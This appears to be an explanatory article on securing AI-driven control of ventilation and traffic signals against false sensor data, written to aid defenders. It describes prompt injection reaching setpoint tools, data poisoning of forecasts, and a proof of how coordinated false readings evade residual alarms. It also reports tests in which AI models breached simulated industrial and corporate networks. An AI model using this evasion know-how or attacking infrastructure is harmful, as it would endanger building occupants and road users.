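# Cyber security of AI systems that control infrastructure from live sensor data

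## How live sensor data comes to control equipment

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the controller in a traffic signal cabinet or the system that runs a building's fans. For decades, these controllers have responded to sensor readings according to fixed rules. Cities and building owners now add software that collects readings from many sensors, estimates the state of a whole building or road network, predicts what comes next, and recommends or sends new commands. Some of this software uses machine learning, so its predictions come from patterns in past data instead of rules written by an engineer. Its cyber security differs from that of an office network because a false reading can change what physical equipment does, such as closing the air damper to a full classroom or holding a green light for an empty road.

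Two ordinary systems show how a reading becomes a movement: ventilation that follows carbon dioxide, and a traffic signal that follows vehicles.

### A room and its carbon dioxide

People breathe out carbon dioxide, so its concentration in a room rises with the number of people there. Engineers measure it for that reason. Big Ladder Software's *Demand Controlled Ventilation* explains that the gas serves as an indicator of occupancy and is not a contaminant of concern in most buildings.

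A classroom sensor measures 800 parts per million (ppm). A gateway, which translates between the sensor's protocol and the building's network, passes the reading to the building automation system, the OT that runs heating, ventilation and cooling, and the system stores it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes an installation that logs its sensors once a minute.

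In a simple building, the number then goes directly into a rule. In a more complex one, it first goes to a state estimator, which combines many readings with a model to estimate what no sensor measures directly, such as how many people are present. A forecast predicts how that state will change, and an optimiser searches for setpoints (the target values a controller tries to hold) that keep the air acceptable using the least energy. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues point out that room air changes slowly enough to leave several minutes for this search between adjustments. The local controller receives the new setpoint and drives an actuator, here the motor of a damper. More outdoor air enters, the concentration falls, and the sensor measures the result.

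In an addendum to its Guideline 36, ASHRAE (2024), the American society of heating and ventilation engineers, gives two versions of the simple rule for turning a carbon dioxide reading into an airflow. Under the society's own ventilation standard, the controller's output rises in a straight line from 0% at the outdoor concentration, which designers may take as 400 ppm, to 100% at the room's maximum. Under California's code, the maximum is 1,000 ppm, and the output stays at 0% until the reading reaches 800 ppm.

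Suppose the room has reached 1,000 ppm and the sensor reads 200 ppm low. The Californian controller receives a reading of 800 ppm and adds no ventilation. The other rule, with the same maximum, still produces an output of (800 − 400) / (1,000 − 400), or 67%. The same sensor error has very different physical effects because of one line of control logic.

ASHRAE also specifies that the system should flag a sensor that reads below 300 ppm, or one that stays above 600 ppm when the room has been unused for more than two hours. The system should also raise an alarm when the concentration exceeds the maximum by 10% for more than ten minutes. These rules catch many broken sensors, but a sensor stuck at 500 ppm would trigger none of them, even when the room is full.

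This control process is slow. In Johnson Controls' *CO2 DCV operation*, the product documentation for one rooftop unit, the minimum damper position rises by 5% every 30 minutes while a room is over its setpoint. The air also responds slowly to changes in ventilation. A simulated building described below uses a time constant of 45 minutes, so after a change the air moves about 28% of the way to its new level in 15 minutes and 63% in 45 minutes.

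### A signal and its vehicles

Traffic signals operate on a timescale of seconds. Their sensors are usually wire loops under the road surface or cameras above it, though some newer systems also accept radio reports of position and speed from vehicles. When a vehicle enters the detection zone, the controller registers a "call", a record that someone is waiting for green.

The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, in an edition that the US Federal Highway Administration has since replaced, describes how vehicle detectors control the length of a green light. The green lasts at least a set minimum, typically 10 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a fast main road. After that, it continues until a short timer, called the passage time, runs out and the phase "gaps out". Each new vehicle restarts the timer. If vehicles keep arriving while others wait on a conflicting approach, the green ends at a set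 maximum, which the manual recommends partly as a guard against broken detectors.

The passage time is very short. University of Idaho's *Timing Processes on One Approach*, a teaching text, derives it from the headway *h*, the time between one vehicle and the next. The detector stays occupied for as long as a vehicle takes to travel the length of the zone plus its own length, so the empty time between two vehicles is

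$$t_u = h - \frac{L_d + L_v}{v}$$

where *L_d* is the length of the zone, *L_v* that of the vehicle and *v* its speed. At 25 miles an hour, with a 22-foot zone and a 20-foot vehicle, the detector is occupied for 1.1 seconds. In the text's single-lane data, 99% of headways in a departing queue were no longer than 3.1 seconds. A passage time of 2.0 seconds therefore keeps the green for nearly the whole queue.

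The controller then sends a low-voltage command to the actuator, a load switch, which puts mains power on the right lamp, according to Traffic Control Corporation's *Traffic Signal Load Switches*. The cabinet also holds a conflict monitor, which the U.S. Access Board lists among the standard components and which newer cabinets replace with a "malfunction management unit". The monitor checks the lamp circuits for combinations that must never occur, such as green on two crossing roads. It is an interlock, a separate mechanism that blocks unsafe states whatever the main controller commands. It receives no queue data, so it does not block a green that is lawful but far too long. Drivers respond to the lamps, the queue moves, and the detector registers the change.

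More elaborate designs add the same middle stages as the building example. *Autonomous Traffic Signal Optimization Using Digital Twin and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes small computers at each intersection that clean the raw data, a shared store of delays and queue lengths, and a model of the network in which software tests signal timings before use. Such designs are still mostly proposals. The review *Digital Twins for Intelligent Intersections* (2025) found that two-way feedback and closed-loop deployment were still missing. But the basic loop from detector to lamp is already in everyday use, and it acts on whatever the detector reports.

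### Digital twins, models and supervisory software

The model in the middle is often called a digital twin, a term that vendors and researchers use loosely. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (Voas, Mell and colleagues, 2025), a report (IR 8356) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves the formal definition to standards bodies. Its own simple definition, a virtual representation of a real or perceived entity, is broad enough to include an architect's drawing. The report also cites an industry consortium's description, which adds that the representation is "synchronized at a specified frequency and fidelity".

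In the narrower sense, a digital twin is a software model of a physical system that is kept up to date with data from that system. This synchronisation matters most for security because it is the channel through which false data arrives. The term is often used more loosely. *InterSim* (2026) applies it to models of intersections that are built from engineering documents and traffic data and that people drive through in a simulator. Corrupting one of these models could spoil a study but could not change the traffic lights at the real intersection.

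Voas and colleagues sort digital twins by whether they are used to view a static model, run a simulation, monitor in real time or command in real time. Real-time command needs links in both directions between the twin and the equipment. When a user changes the model, the twin translates the change into detailed commands for the equipment. Kulik, Gomes and colleagues, in *Towards Secure Digital Twins*, use "digital shadow" for a model that only monitors and reserve "twin" for one that can also adapt the system's behaviour.

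Ordinary supervisory control software, known as SCADA, also displays live readings and sends commands. According to Kulik and colleagues, the practical difference is that a twin contains a realistic model of the plant, while SCADA mostly connects an operator to the plant. An attacker can try to corrupt that model too. The paper's example is a heated box with a temperature controller. A Kalman filter, a standard method of estimating a system's state from noisy measurements, compares the readings with the model. If the two diverge, as when someone opens the lid, other software runs simulations, fits new parameters and rewrites the controller's settings. An attacker who feeds false temperatures to the filter could therefore lead the system to compute an unsafe control policy without forging any command.

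### Advice and command

A decision-support system turns data into recommendations or commands. In advisory mode, a person carries out or approves the recommendation; in closed-loop mode, the software's command takes effect without approval. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a digital twin for buildings whose role expands in stages. At first it only monitors, and the existing controllers run as before. Later it forecasts conditions and suggests setpoints, which reach the equipment through the building system's standard control loops.

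Software that "suggests" settings or provides "decision support" may or may not need a person to carry out its recommendations. That depends on whether it has a write path, which is any route by which software can change a setpoint, command or program in a controller. If an operator reads a recommended setpoint and types it into a separate workstation, the advisory software has no write path. If the operator clicks "accept" and the software sends the value, the software already has permission to write. Only its interface requires the click, so an intruder who controls the software can skip it. An inventory that lists both products as "advisory" hides this difference, so it is more useful for an owner to identify which accounts and connections can write to a controller.

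Settings upstream of the controller need the same scrutiny as the controller itself. *Video Detector* (2026) describes a camera system that replaces buried detector loops with virtual ones drawn on the image. Staff at the traffic centre can move these loops and change their sensitivity remotely. Moving a loop changes which vehicles the signal controller serves, even if nobody changes the controller itself.

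Removing the write path still leaves some danger, because a person can act on false information. Voas and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the displayed status of an object, leading the operator to damage it. Closed-loop control removes the pause in which someone might notice the error. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cyber security agency CISA and partners in six other countries warn that with active systems, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

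### Where the software sits

The same guidance uses the Purdue model, a long-established scheme that sorts industrial computers by their distance from the physical process. The table lists the agencies' examples of AI at each level and shows roughly where the two running examples fit.

| Level | Agencies' examples of AI | Ventilation | Traffic signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Source of data for training models | CO2 sensor, damper motor | Loop or camera, lamps |
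| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a safe state | Room or air-handler controller | Controller in the cabinet |
| 2: local supervision | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to operators | Operator's screen for the plant | Software coordinating nearby signals |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators | Data store for the building or campus | Traffic management centre |
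| 4 and 5: business networks | Workflow optimisation, joint analysis of OT and office data | Energy reporting | Planning and performance reports |

CISA and its partners place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. In most of these examples, the model analyses data or gives advice.

A digital twin that runs in a vendor's cloud and sends setpoints fits the scheme badly, because it computes at the top level or outside the scheme but controls equipment at the bottom. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the OT network without giving anyone standing access back in. Such a design works for a twin that only monitors equipment, but a twin that sends setpoints also needs a path back into the network.

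### Wrong, missing and late data

Three kinds of data failure can affect a controller. An integrity failure means the value is wrong, an availability failure means no value arrives, and a timing failure means a correct value arrives too late to still be accurate. Confidentiality also matters because readings reveal when a building is empty, but a leak does not directly affect how the equipment runs.

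How much each failure matters depends on the equipment. A traffic detector that constantly reports a vehicle can extend a green light to its maximum whenever others are waiting. One that reports nothing may cause the controller to skip a side street, unless engineers have set a "recall", which automatically requests a green in every cycle. A vehicle report that arrives three seconds late misses a two-second passage time, so the green may end in front of a moving queue. The same delay makes no difference to a classroom. Voas and colleagues list accurate timestamps among the conditions for trusting a digital twin, because without them software cannot tell an old reading from a new one.

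Wrong sensor readings do not always cause harm. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin* (Saad Saoud, 2026) simulated 20 rooms for 30 days, with a decision every 15 minutes on whether to boost ventilation. It compared a controller that used imperfect sensor readings with one given the true concentration. Their decisions differed 2.59% of the time, and 7.00% when the sensors drifted eight times as fast. Even with the faster drift, the share of time above 1,000 ppm differed by only about 0.2 percentage points, because needless boosts roughly balanced missed ones and the concentration changed too slowly for the remaining errors to have much effect. Cleaning the data by taking the median of the last three readings raised the share of differing decisions from 2.59% to 6.31%, because the filter made the controller slower to react.

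The simulation does not represent a real building, and its drift fluctuated around zero. An attacker would instead choose a constant bias, which Saad Saoud notes could do more damage.

A sensor fault and an attack can produce the same symptom. The Ohio Department of Transportation's *733 Traffic Signal Controller Material* requires controllers to log detectors that call constantly or never call, and either could result from a damaged loop or a forged signal. But unlike a fault, an attack is deliberate, so the attacker can choose the value, the hour and the room, and can stay inside the alarm limits. Years of operating with broken sensors are therefore weaker evidence that a system can resist attack than its owner may think.

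Safety and security are also separate properties. CISA uses "safety" to mean freedom from physical harm to people or property, and "security" to mean the protection of information and information systems. A perfectly secure traffic signal can be unsafe if an engineer sets its minimum green time too short for pedestrians. The monitor in a signal's cabinet may also keep it from ever showing two conflicting greens, even if the signal is badly secured.

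### What different kinds of evidence can show

Threat analyses like that of Kulik and colleagues describe what an attacker could do, without establishing that anyone has done it or how often. Mathematical proofs can show that a given detector must miss certain false data, but they apply only to the extent that the equations describe the real plant. Controlled experiments measure an effect, and the result applies to other sites only if the test system had realistic equipment, timing and safeguards.

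Inspections of installed equipment show which weaknesses exist at the inspected sites, but not whether anyone has exploited them. Surveys show what operators know or believe about their own systems, so they miss attacks that nobody noticed. Incident reports prove that something happened, but owners disclose selectively and often cannot establish the cause. Engineering reports on ordinary breakdowns are useful because they show how often sensors fail with no attacker involved, and any alarm has to distinguish attacks from those failures. Standards record what experts think owners should do. Finding out whether a particular owner did it requires an audit, whose findings apply only to the date and systems it covered.

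## Threat models: who can attack and how a false reading reaches equipment

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker could do to a particular system. It lists the assets to protect, the access the attacker starts with, what the attacker knows and wants, and what they cannot do. In a threat model for a school's ventilation, the asset might be enough fresh air in 40 classrooms, and the attacker might be someone who has stolen a maintenance contractor's login to the gateway that relays sensor readings. They know the target carbon dioxide level but not how many pupils each room holds, and they want to make the air stuffy without setting off an alarm. They cannot close a damper beyond the minimum position that a technician fixed mechanically.

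An auditor can test every part of that statement, for example by checking whether the contractor's login can alter readings. A warning that "hackers could attack the building" is too vague to test. A threat model should state the attacker's limits as carefully as the threats, because a safeguard that works against someone who can falsify one sensor may fail against someone who can falsify all of them.

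### Who might attack

The people with the easiest access to sensors often need no computer skills to attack them. A pupil can reach the sensor on a classroom wall, and a driver passes over a detector in the road. They can usually affect only one room or junction, and their aim may be as minor as getting an earlier green light.

A remote intruder may be a criminal who wants a ransom or a group working for a government. Employees and contractors already have valid passwords and know the plant. Kulik and colleagues consider insiders well placed to corrupt a digital twin's model, because several organisations often develop the model in a shared code repository. Someone who breaks into a supplier may reach all its customers through one software update or maintenance account.

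An attacker needs both access to the machinery and knowledge of how it works to cause a chosen physical effect. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026), which summarises a quarterly review by the security company Kaspersky, argues that this knowledge has been scarce. Sending a command to an industrial controller has been easy for years, but it takes engineering knowledge to work out which valve positions will flood a refrigeration compressor with liquid, as an intruder at an Israeli food producer did.

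A digital twin can supply some of that knowledge. Voas and colleagues note that an attacker who takes over a twin gets an up-to-date replica of the equipment, with high-level controls that are easier to understand than raw signals. CISA and its partners warn that pooled operating data can help an attacker plan a more precise physical effect. In a building with hundreds of numbered data points, the twin's labelled floor plan may show which one moves the damper in Room 12. The twin therefore belongs on the list of assets, even if it only monitors the equipment.

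### Where false data can enter

The table follows the loop from the sensor to the operator's screen. The effects are inferences from how the two example systems work, and only an inspection can show which of them are possible in a particular installation.

| Entry point | What an attacker could alter | Likely effect on ventilation | Likely effect on traffic signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical sensor | The device or its immediate surroundings | One room gets too little or too much air | One approach loses its green or keeps it too long |
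| Gateway | Readings from every sensor behind it | A whole floor gets the wrong airflow | Several approaches get the wrong green times |
| Data interface | Values passing between programs | The optimiser cuts airflow to rooms it counts as empty | Software gives time to a road with no queue |
| Stored history | Past readings | Fans start late because the forecast is wrong | New timing plans fit traffic that never existed |
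| Model and training data | Parameters, code or examples | Airflow is wrong whenever certain conditions recur | Green times are wrong at certain hours |
| Cloud host | Its calculations, or whether they arrive | Setpoints across many buildings are wrong or stop changing | Plans for a whole network are wrong or out of date |
| Vendor access | Settings and software at many sites | Fans stop or run needlessly at several customers | Detection zones or timings change at many junctions |
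| Write path | Setpoints, commands or programs | A damper closes although every reading is correct | Greens shorten although every detector works |
| Operator display | What staff see | Staff leave a stuffy room alone | Staff send out a plan for a jam that does not exist |

Attacks at different points need different defences. Kulik and colleagues propose digital signatures, which let the receiving software check that a reading came from the right device and that nobody changed it on the way. Signatures protect readings as they pass through the gateway and data interface, as long as the attacker has not stolen the signing key. They don't help if someone has placed a sensor in unrepresentative air, because the sensor will correctly sign a misleading reading. Cheap sensors may also lack the computing power to sign readings without delay.

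According to Kulik and colleagues, an attacker needs a foothold in the network and the correct data format to insert believable readings. Delaying the data can be enough to put a digital twin out of sync with the plant. An attacker who only watches the volume of traffic may learn which equipment is active without decoding any messages. Watching traffic has no physical effect by itself, but it can help someone choose when to act.

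False entries in stored history can outlast the intrusion. MITRE's *Unauthorized Message* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, includes a case in which software overwrites a device's values in the historian, the database of past readings. If the owner removes the intruder but keeps the records, the next forecast will still use the false data.

An AI system hosted in the cloud also depends on its network connection. CISA and its partners note that some devices with built-in AI need internet access to work, and that cloud-based supervision can add delay. If the host stops responding, the effect depends on whether the local controller keeps the last setpoint it received or returns to its own rule.

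### Attacks on the model itself

Machine learning adds attack routes that a controller with fixed rules does not have. In data poisoning, an attacker alters the examples a model learns from. Suppose a school's ventilation system uses a model that learns to predict occupancy from last year's records, and someone has edited them so that the school looks empty on Monday mornings. The model will predict an empty school every Monday morning, and the fans will start late even though every live sensor is accurate. If the software retrains itself on recent readings, an attacker who can falsify live data can also influence the training without access to the training system.

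An attacker can also craft an input to mislead a trained model. For example, a camera detector may use a neural network to recognise vehicles, and a carefully chosen change to the scene could make it miss one. The camera works and the image is genuine, so checks on the camera and the communications network find nothing wrong. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes access to the physical place where a model's data originates as a form of access to the model. By that definition, a person on the pavement has some access to a traffic signal controller that uses a camera.

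Prompt injection is a threat where a large language model supervises equipment or advises the people who do. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of its original instructions. In a building, that text could be a tenant's complaint or a maintenance note. A model that only drafts a daily summary would produce a misleading one, but if it can also call a function that changes setpoints, the injected instructions could move a damper. ATLAS warns that AI agents may have access to tools that their users cannot reach directly.

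ATLAS grades each attack technique by how well attackers or researchers have established it. Direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the user, is graded "realized", which means it has been seen in real incidents. Indirect prompt injection, where the text comes from another source, has the lower grade "demonstrated", as does misuse of an agent's tools. These grades are not specific to buildings or traffic signals. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because the models are not reliable enough and can produce plausible but false information.

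### How MITRE's two catalogues divide the ground

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains both ATLAS and an older catalogue, ATT&CK for ICS (industrial control systems), which it released to the public in 2020. According to *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025), the ICS catalogue concentrates on levels 0 to 2 of the Purdue model, from field devices to local supervision.

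ATT&CK for ICS groups attackers' methods under twelve "tactics", or immediate goals. MITRE's *Impair Process Control* (2018) describes one that covers changed parameters, unauthorised commands and false reports about the state of the plant. Another, "Inhibit Response Function", covers attempts to stop safety systems or operators from responding to a hazard. The catalogue also lists blocked messages, which correspond to missing data.

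ATLAS covers attacks on the model and the software around it, including model theft, poisoned data, crafted inputs and prompt injection. MITRE (2026) reports that one project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to ATLAS, so a checklist based on an old version will have gaps.

An attack on a closed-loop system can span both catalogues. If someone poisons a forecast, the method falls under ATLAS, but the harm occurs when a damper closes, which falls under ATT&CK for ICS. Authorised software sends the command to close the damper in the correct format, so a search for unauthorised commands will not find it. Comparing the reported value with an independent second measurement, one of MITRE's suggestions for detecting false reports, is more useful here. Neither catalogue includes estimates of how likely an attack is or how much it would change airflow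 or traffic at a particular site.

### A false reading in one classroom

A simple mass balance shows how large the physical effect can be. People add carbon dioxide to a room at a rate *G*, and ventilation replaces room air with outdoor air at a rate *Q*. For a well-mixed room of volume *V*, the concentration *C* changes according to

$$V\frac{dC}{dt} = G - Q\,(C - C_{out})$$

where *C_out* is the outdoor concentration. When the room reaches a steady state, the left side is zero, which gives

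$$C = C_{out} + \frac{G}{Q}$$

Thirty people who together emit 0.15 litres per second, in a room with outdoor air at 420 ppm and a target of 920 ppm, need an airflow of 0.15 / 0.0005, or 300 litres per second. (The difference of 500 ppm is 0.0005 as a fraction.)

Suppose the sensor reads 300 ppm low. The controller reduces the airflow until the reading reaches the target of 920 ppm, which the display also shows. The true concentration is then 1,220 ppm, which is 800 ppm above outdoor air, so the airflow is 0.15 / 0.0008, or 187.5 litres per second.

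The table compares this with an accurate sensor and with one that reads 300 ppm high. The last column shows how many people a digital twin would estimate from the displayed reading and the measured airflow, assuming each person produces 0.005 litres of CO2 per second.

| Sensor error | Display | True concentration | Airflow | People inferred by the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 920 ppm | 920 ppm | 300 L/s | 30 |
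| 300 ppm low | 920 ppm | 1,220 ppm | 187.5 L/s | 19 |
| 300 ppm high | 920 ppm | 620 ppm | 750 L/s | 75 |

The calculation assumes that the controller keeps adjusting the airflow until the reading matches the target, and that the fan and damper can supply that airflow. A minimum airflow set in the local controller would limit the damage from a falsely low reading.

The drop in outdoor air from 10 to 6.25 litres per second per person matters more than the 1,220 ppm of carbon dioxide itself, because anything else the occupants give off at a steady rate, such as odours, also builds up to 1.6 times its former level. The falsely high reading leaves the air cleaner but results in two and a half times the airflow, which uses more energy.

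ASHRAE's rule should catch a constant error of this size overnight. When the room empties and the true CO2 level falls towards 420 ppm, the sensor will read about 120 ppm, well below the 300 ppm at which the rule flags a fault. The rule would miss an error present only during lessons. Checking the class register might reveal it, because the twin infers 19 people when the register lists 30. If nobody makes that comparison, the wrong figure enters the stored history, and a forecast trained on it will predict 19 people for the next day.

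### The same harm without an attacker

Ordinary failures can affect the same room just as badly. Suppose the gateway loses contact with the sensor before the lesson and keeps repeating its last reading, 500 ppm. The controller leaves the airflow at its minimum, say 100 litres per second, and with 30 people inside, the carbon dioxide level rises towards 1,920 ppm. The reading on the screen was correct when the sensor took it, so only its age reveals the problem, and many displays do not show the age.

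Clock errors can disrupt equipment even when every sensor works. Neighbouring traffic signals often run on a common cycle, with each green starting a fixed time after the one upstream. For signals 1,100 feet apart and traffic at 25 miles an hour, that offset is 30 seconds. If the clock in the second cabinet is 20 seconds slow, the second signal turns green 20 seconds late and a queue forms. In a school, a clock left an hour slow after the change to summer time can start the ventilation fans after the first lesson has begun. Wrong timestamps also distort models fitted to past data, since the carbon dioxide level in a room may appear to fall before the ventilation damper opens.

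Model drift is a loss of accuracy that occurs as the real system comes to differ from the data used to build the model. CISA and its partners attribute it to new data that the training set did not represent and to changes in the process itself. Suppose software that sets a classroom's airflow from a forecast alone has learned that 20 people use the room, so it supplies 200 litres per second. If a new timetable puts 30 people there, the carbon dioxide concentration settles at 1,170 ppm, close to the result of the falsified sensor. A new school or a permanent lane closure can make a traffic forecast inaccurate in the same way.

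Drift also makes attacks harder to recognise. Operators who see the model disagree with the sensors every week may widen the alarm limits or retrain the model on recent data. Wider limits let an attacker change readings further without triggering an alarm, and retraining can teach the model to treat a slow, deliberate change as normal. Researchers have proved that detectors must miss such a change under certain conditions.

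### How one error reaches many rooms or junctions

Some buildings measure outdoor carbon dioxide with one sensor and set every room's target a fixed amount above that reading. If the target is 500 ppm above outdoor air and the sensor reads 720 ppm when the true figure is 420, every room's target rises from 920 to 1,220 ppm. In a school with 40 classrooms of 30 people, that one wrong reading affects 1,200 people, even though all 40 room sensors are accurate. The displays would show each room at its target of 1,220 ppm, so an alarm based on the difference between reading and target would not sound, but an alarm set at a fixed level below 1,220 ppm would.

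A compromised gateway could instead subtract 300 ppm from every room's reading. All the displays would show 920 ppm, and even the fixed alarm would stay silent. Comparing rooms would not reveal the attack, because every reading would be wrong by the same amount. A second sensor in each room adds little protection against this attack if it sends its data through the same gateway, so its data has to reach the checking software by another path.

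Errors can also spread through the equipment itself. Suppose an air handler can deliver 3,000 litres per second, exactly what its ten full classrooms need. If one room's sensor reads 300 ppm high, that room's controller will call for 750 litres per second. If the room gets that much, the other nine are left with 250 each, and their concentration rises to 1,020 ppm. The complaints will then come from those nine rooms, even though their sensors are accurate.

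Faults spread through road networks in a similar way. An upstream detector may supply the arrival forecast for several junctions downstream, so one false count can mistime them all. A long enough queue also blocks the junction behind it, even if the detectors and controller there are working. A shared model can spread an error further, because the next update can send the same corrupted parameters to every junction. Voas and colleagues warn that where one digital twin takes its input from another, a compromised twin can corrupt those linked to it. CISA and its partners also list cascading failure among the risks of AI in OT, because AI can tie actions more tightly together.

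An owner can find these dependencies by listing every sensor, gateway, clock, model and account, and noting how many rooms or junctions would be controlled incorrectly if each one were compromised. The components with the highest numbers need independent checks first.

### How much skill an attacker needs

A laboratory test published on 6 October 2026 by Booz Allen Hamilton, a US defence and technology contractor, weakens the assumption in many threat models that only a few well-funded groups can move from an office network to physical equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* describes the test network, an isolated system in Virginia that stood in for a factory, with real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. Advanced AI models met all eight attack objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the network's outer boundary to acting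 inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes.

The operators told the models which parts of the network to work in but gave them no engineering documents. *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), an article in the Greek technology publication InfoCom, adds that a person had to approve each use of a vulnerability and each action with a physical effect. The test therefore did not measure what the models would do unsupervised.

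It also produced a clear case of a shared component, a supervisory gateway that already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. The model inferred that it could use the gateway to command the equipment and falsify the operators' screens at the same time. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running*, an opinion article, rightly notes that this was an inference and that nobody showed a real operator being deceived by false process data. The article also points out that Booz Allen chose the objectives and the environment, did not name the models, and has not yet had its results independently replicated.

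Other tests suggest that the skill required for an attack is falling, though unevenly. Researchers at the security company Forescout used Claude Opus 4.6 to adapt an existing attack from one industrial controller to another. ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories* reports that this took eight and a half hours and about $536 in model fees, but still needed considerable human expertise. Another company, Frenos, tested how well models plan attacks on water and power systems. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the three best commercial models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, compared with 36% for the best open-weight model, which anyone can download. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have.

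The most recent result concerns the office network, which many intruders would have to get through first. The UK's AI Security Institute had AI models attack a hardened, simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were responding, and the network contained no industrial equipment.

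Threat models for building and traffic networks should now assume that anyone who gets onto the control network can quickly learn what the equipment does. Restricting access still helps, as do settings that nobody can change remotely. In Booz Allen's test, firewalls and network separation slowed the AI models, and in one run a local control setting stopped them from starting a motor remotely. In other cases the models found another way in, so owners need to test each barrier against a persistent attacker.

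## What mathematics proves about undetectable false data

Software that combines readings from many sensors can check whether those readings agree. A broken sensor usually disagrees with its neighbours, so this check catches many faults. But an attacker who controls several sensors can choose false values that agree with one another. For systems that follow known equations, one can prove when such values exist and how many sensors the attacker must control.

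### The residual test

Much of this theory began with electricity grids, where control centres estimate the state of the network from meter readings. The basic model is

$$z = Hx + e$$

where *x* lists the *n* unknown quantities (the state), *z* lists the *m* sensor readings, and *e* is measurement error. *H* is a table of fixed numbers, a matrix, that relates each reading to the state.

For example, if 100 vehicles pass two counters on the same stretch of road, with no junction between them, the state is one number, the traffic flow. Each counter should report the full flow, so *H* is a column of two ones.

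Two imperfect counters rarely agree exactly. The software therefore picks the estimate that makes the squared disagreements as small as possible, giving more weight to accurate sensors:

$$\hat{x} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TWz$$

*W* holds each sensor's weight, which is one divided by the variance of that sensor's error. For two equally accurate counters, the formula gives the average. The residual, *r* = *z* − *Hx̂*, is the difference between the sensors' actual readings and the readings the estimate implies. The test raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

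Engineers set the threshold by deciding how many false alarms they can accept. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its sensor's error variance, follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom. Suppose each counter's error has a standard deviation of 5 vehicles. With two readings and one unknown, a threshold of 6.63 gives a false alarm 1% of the time. The table leaves out ordinary errors to keep the numbers simple.

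| Attack | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Test value | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| Raise one counter by 20 | 120, 100 | 110 | +10, −10 | 8 | Yes |
| Raise both by 20 | 120, 120 | 120 | 0, 0 | 0 | No |

An attacker who controls only one counter can still shift the estimate by a limited amount undetected. Raising that counter's reading by 18 moves the estimate by 9 vehicles and gives a test value of 6.48, just below the threshold.

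### Why matching changes leave no trace

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the last row of the table is a case of a general rule. Suppose the attacker adds *a* = *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any change to the state. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_{bad} = (H^TWH)^{-1}H^TW(z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

and the new residual is

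$$r_{bad} = z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

The estimate moves by *c*, and the residual does not change. On the two-counter road, *c* is 20 and *Hc* is 20 for each counter. Lowering the threshold or using a more sophisticated test of the same residuals does not help, because they are the same as they would have been without the false data.

Liu and colleagues also proved that such an attack always exists if the attacker controls more than *m* − *n* sensors. For example, if two roads merge into a third and each has a counter, there are three readings (*m* = 3) but only two unknowns (*n* = 2), because the flow on the third road is the sum of the other two. Controlling any two counters is therefore enough. The attacker could add 20 to the count on one incoming road and 20 to the count on the merged road.

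An attacker may need fewer sensors in a large network, because each part of the state affects only a few nearby sensors. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker usually needed only 10 of them to put a chosen error into one chosen part of the estimate.

The same algebra shows which sensors to protect. If the attacker cannot alter a sensor, the entry of *Hc* for that sensor must be zero. If the protected sensors determine the whole state, the only solution is *c* = 0, so no hidden change is possible. One protected counter is enough for the two-counter road, and any two are enough for the merge.

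The proof assumes the attacker knows *H*. Liu and colleagues point out that a power grid's layout changes often because of maintenance and outages, that its control centre guards this information, and that experienced operators might notice something odd. For a road network, an attacker could work out much of *H* from a public map.

### How many false sensors software can correct

Detecting a false reading is easier than finding out which sensor produced it. If two counters report 120 and 100, either could be wrong. If a third reports 100, the reading of 120 is the false one, provided that at most one of the three is false.

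Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, turned this idea into an exact condition. For a single set of readings, software can recover the state despite any *q* false sensors if and only if

$$|\mathrm{supp}(Hd)| > 2q \quad \text{for every } d \neq 0$$

Here *d* is the difference between two possible states, and the left side counts the sensors whose true readings would differ between them. If four counters on one road report 100, 100, 120 and 120, either pair could be false, and there is no way to tell which from the readings alone. Since the count cannot exceed the total number of sensors, exact recovery is possible only if fewer than half of the sensors are false.

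It is necessary that fewer than half the readings are false, but this is not always enough. At the merge, one false counter out of three is less than half, but a change in one incoming flow affects only two counters, so the condition fails for *q* = 1. The software can detect that something is wrong but cannot identify which counter is false.

A series of readings can help if the software has an accurate model of how the state changes from one moment to the next. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems then reach the limit of just under half, after at most *n* steps. They also proved that if a controller can keep the plant stable despite false sensors, software can also work out the state despite them, so a more sophisticated controller cannot avoid the problem.

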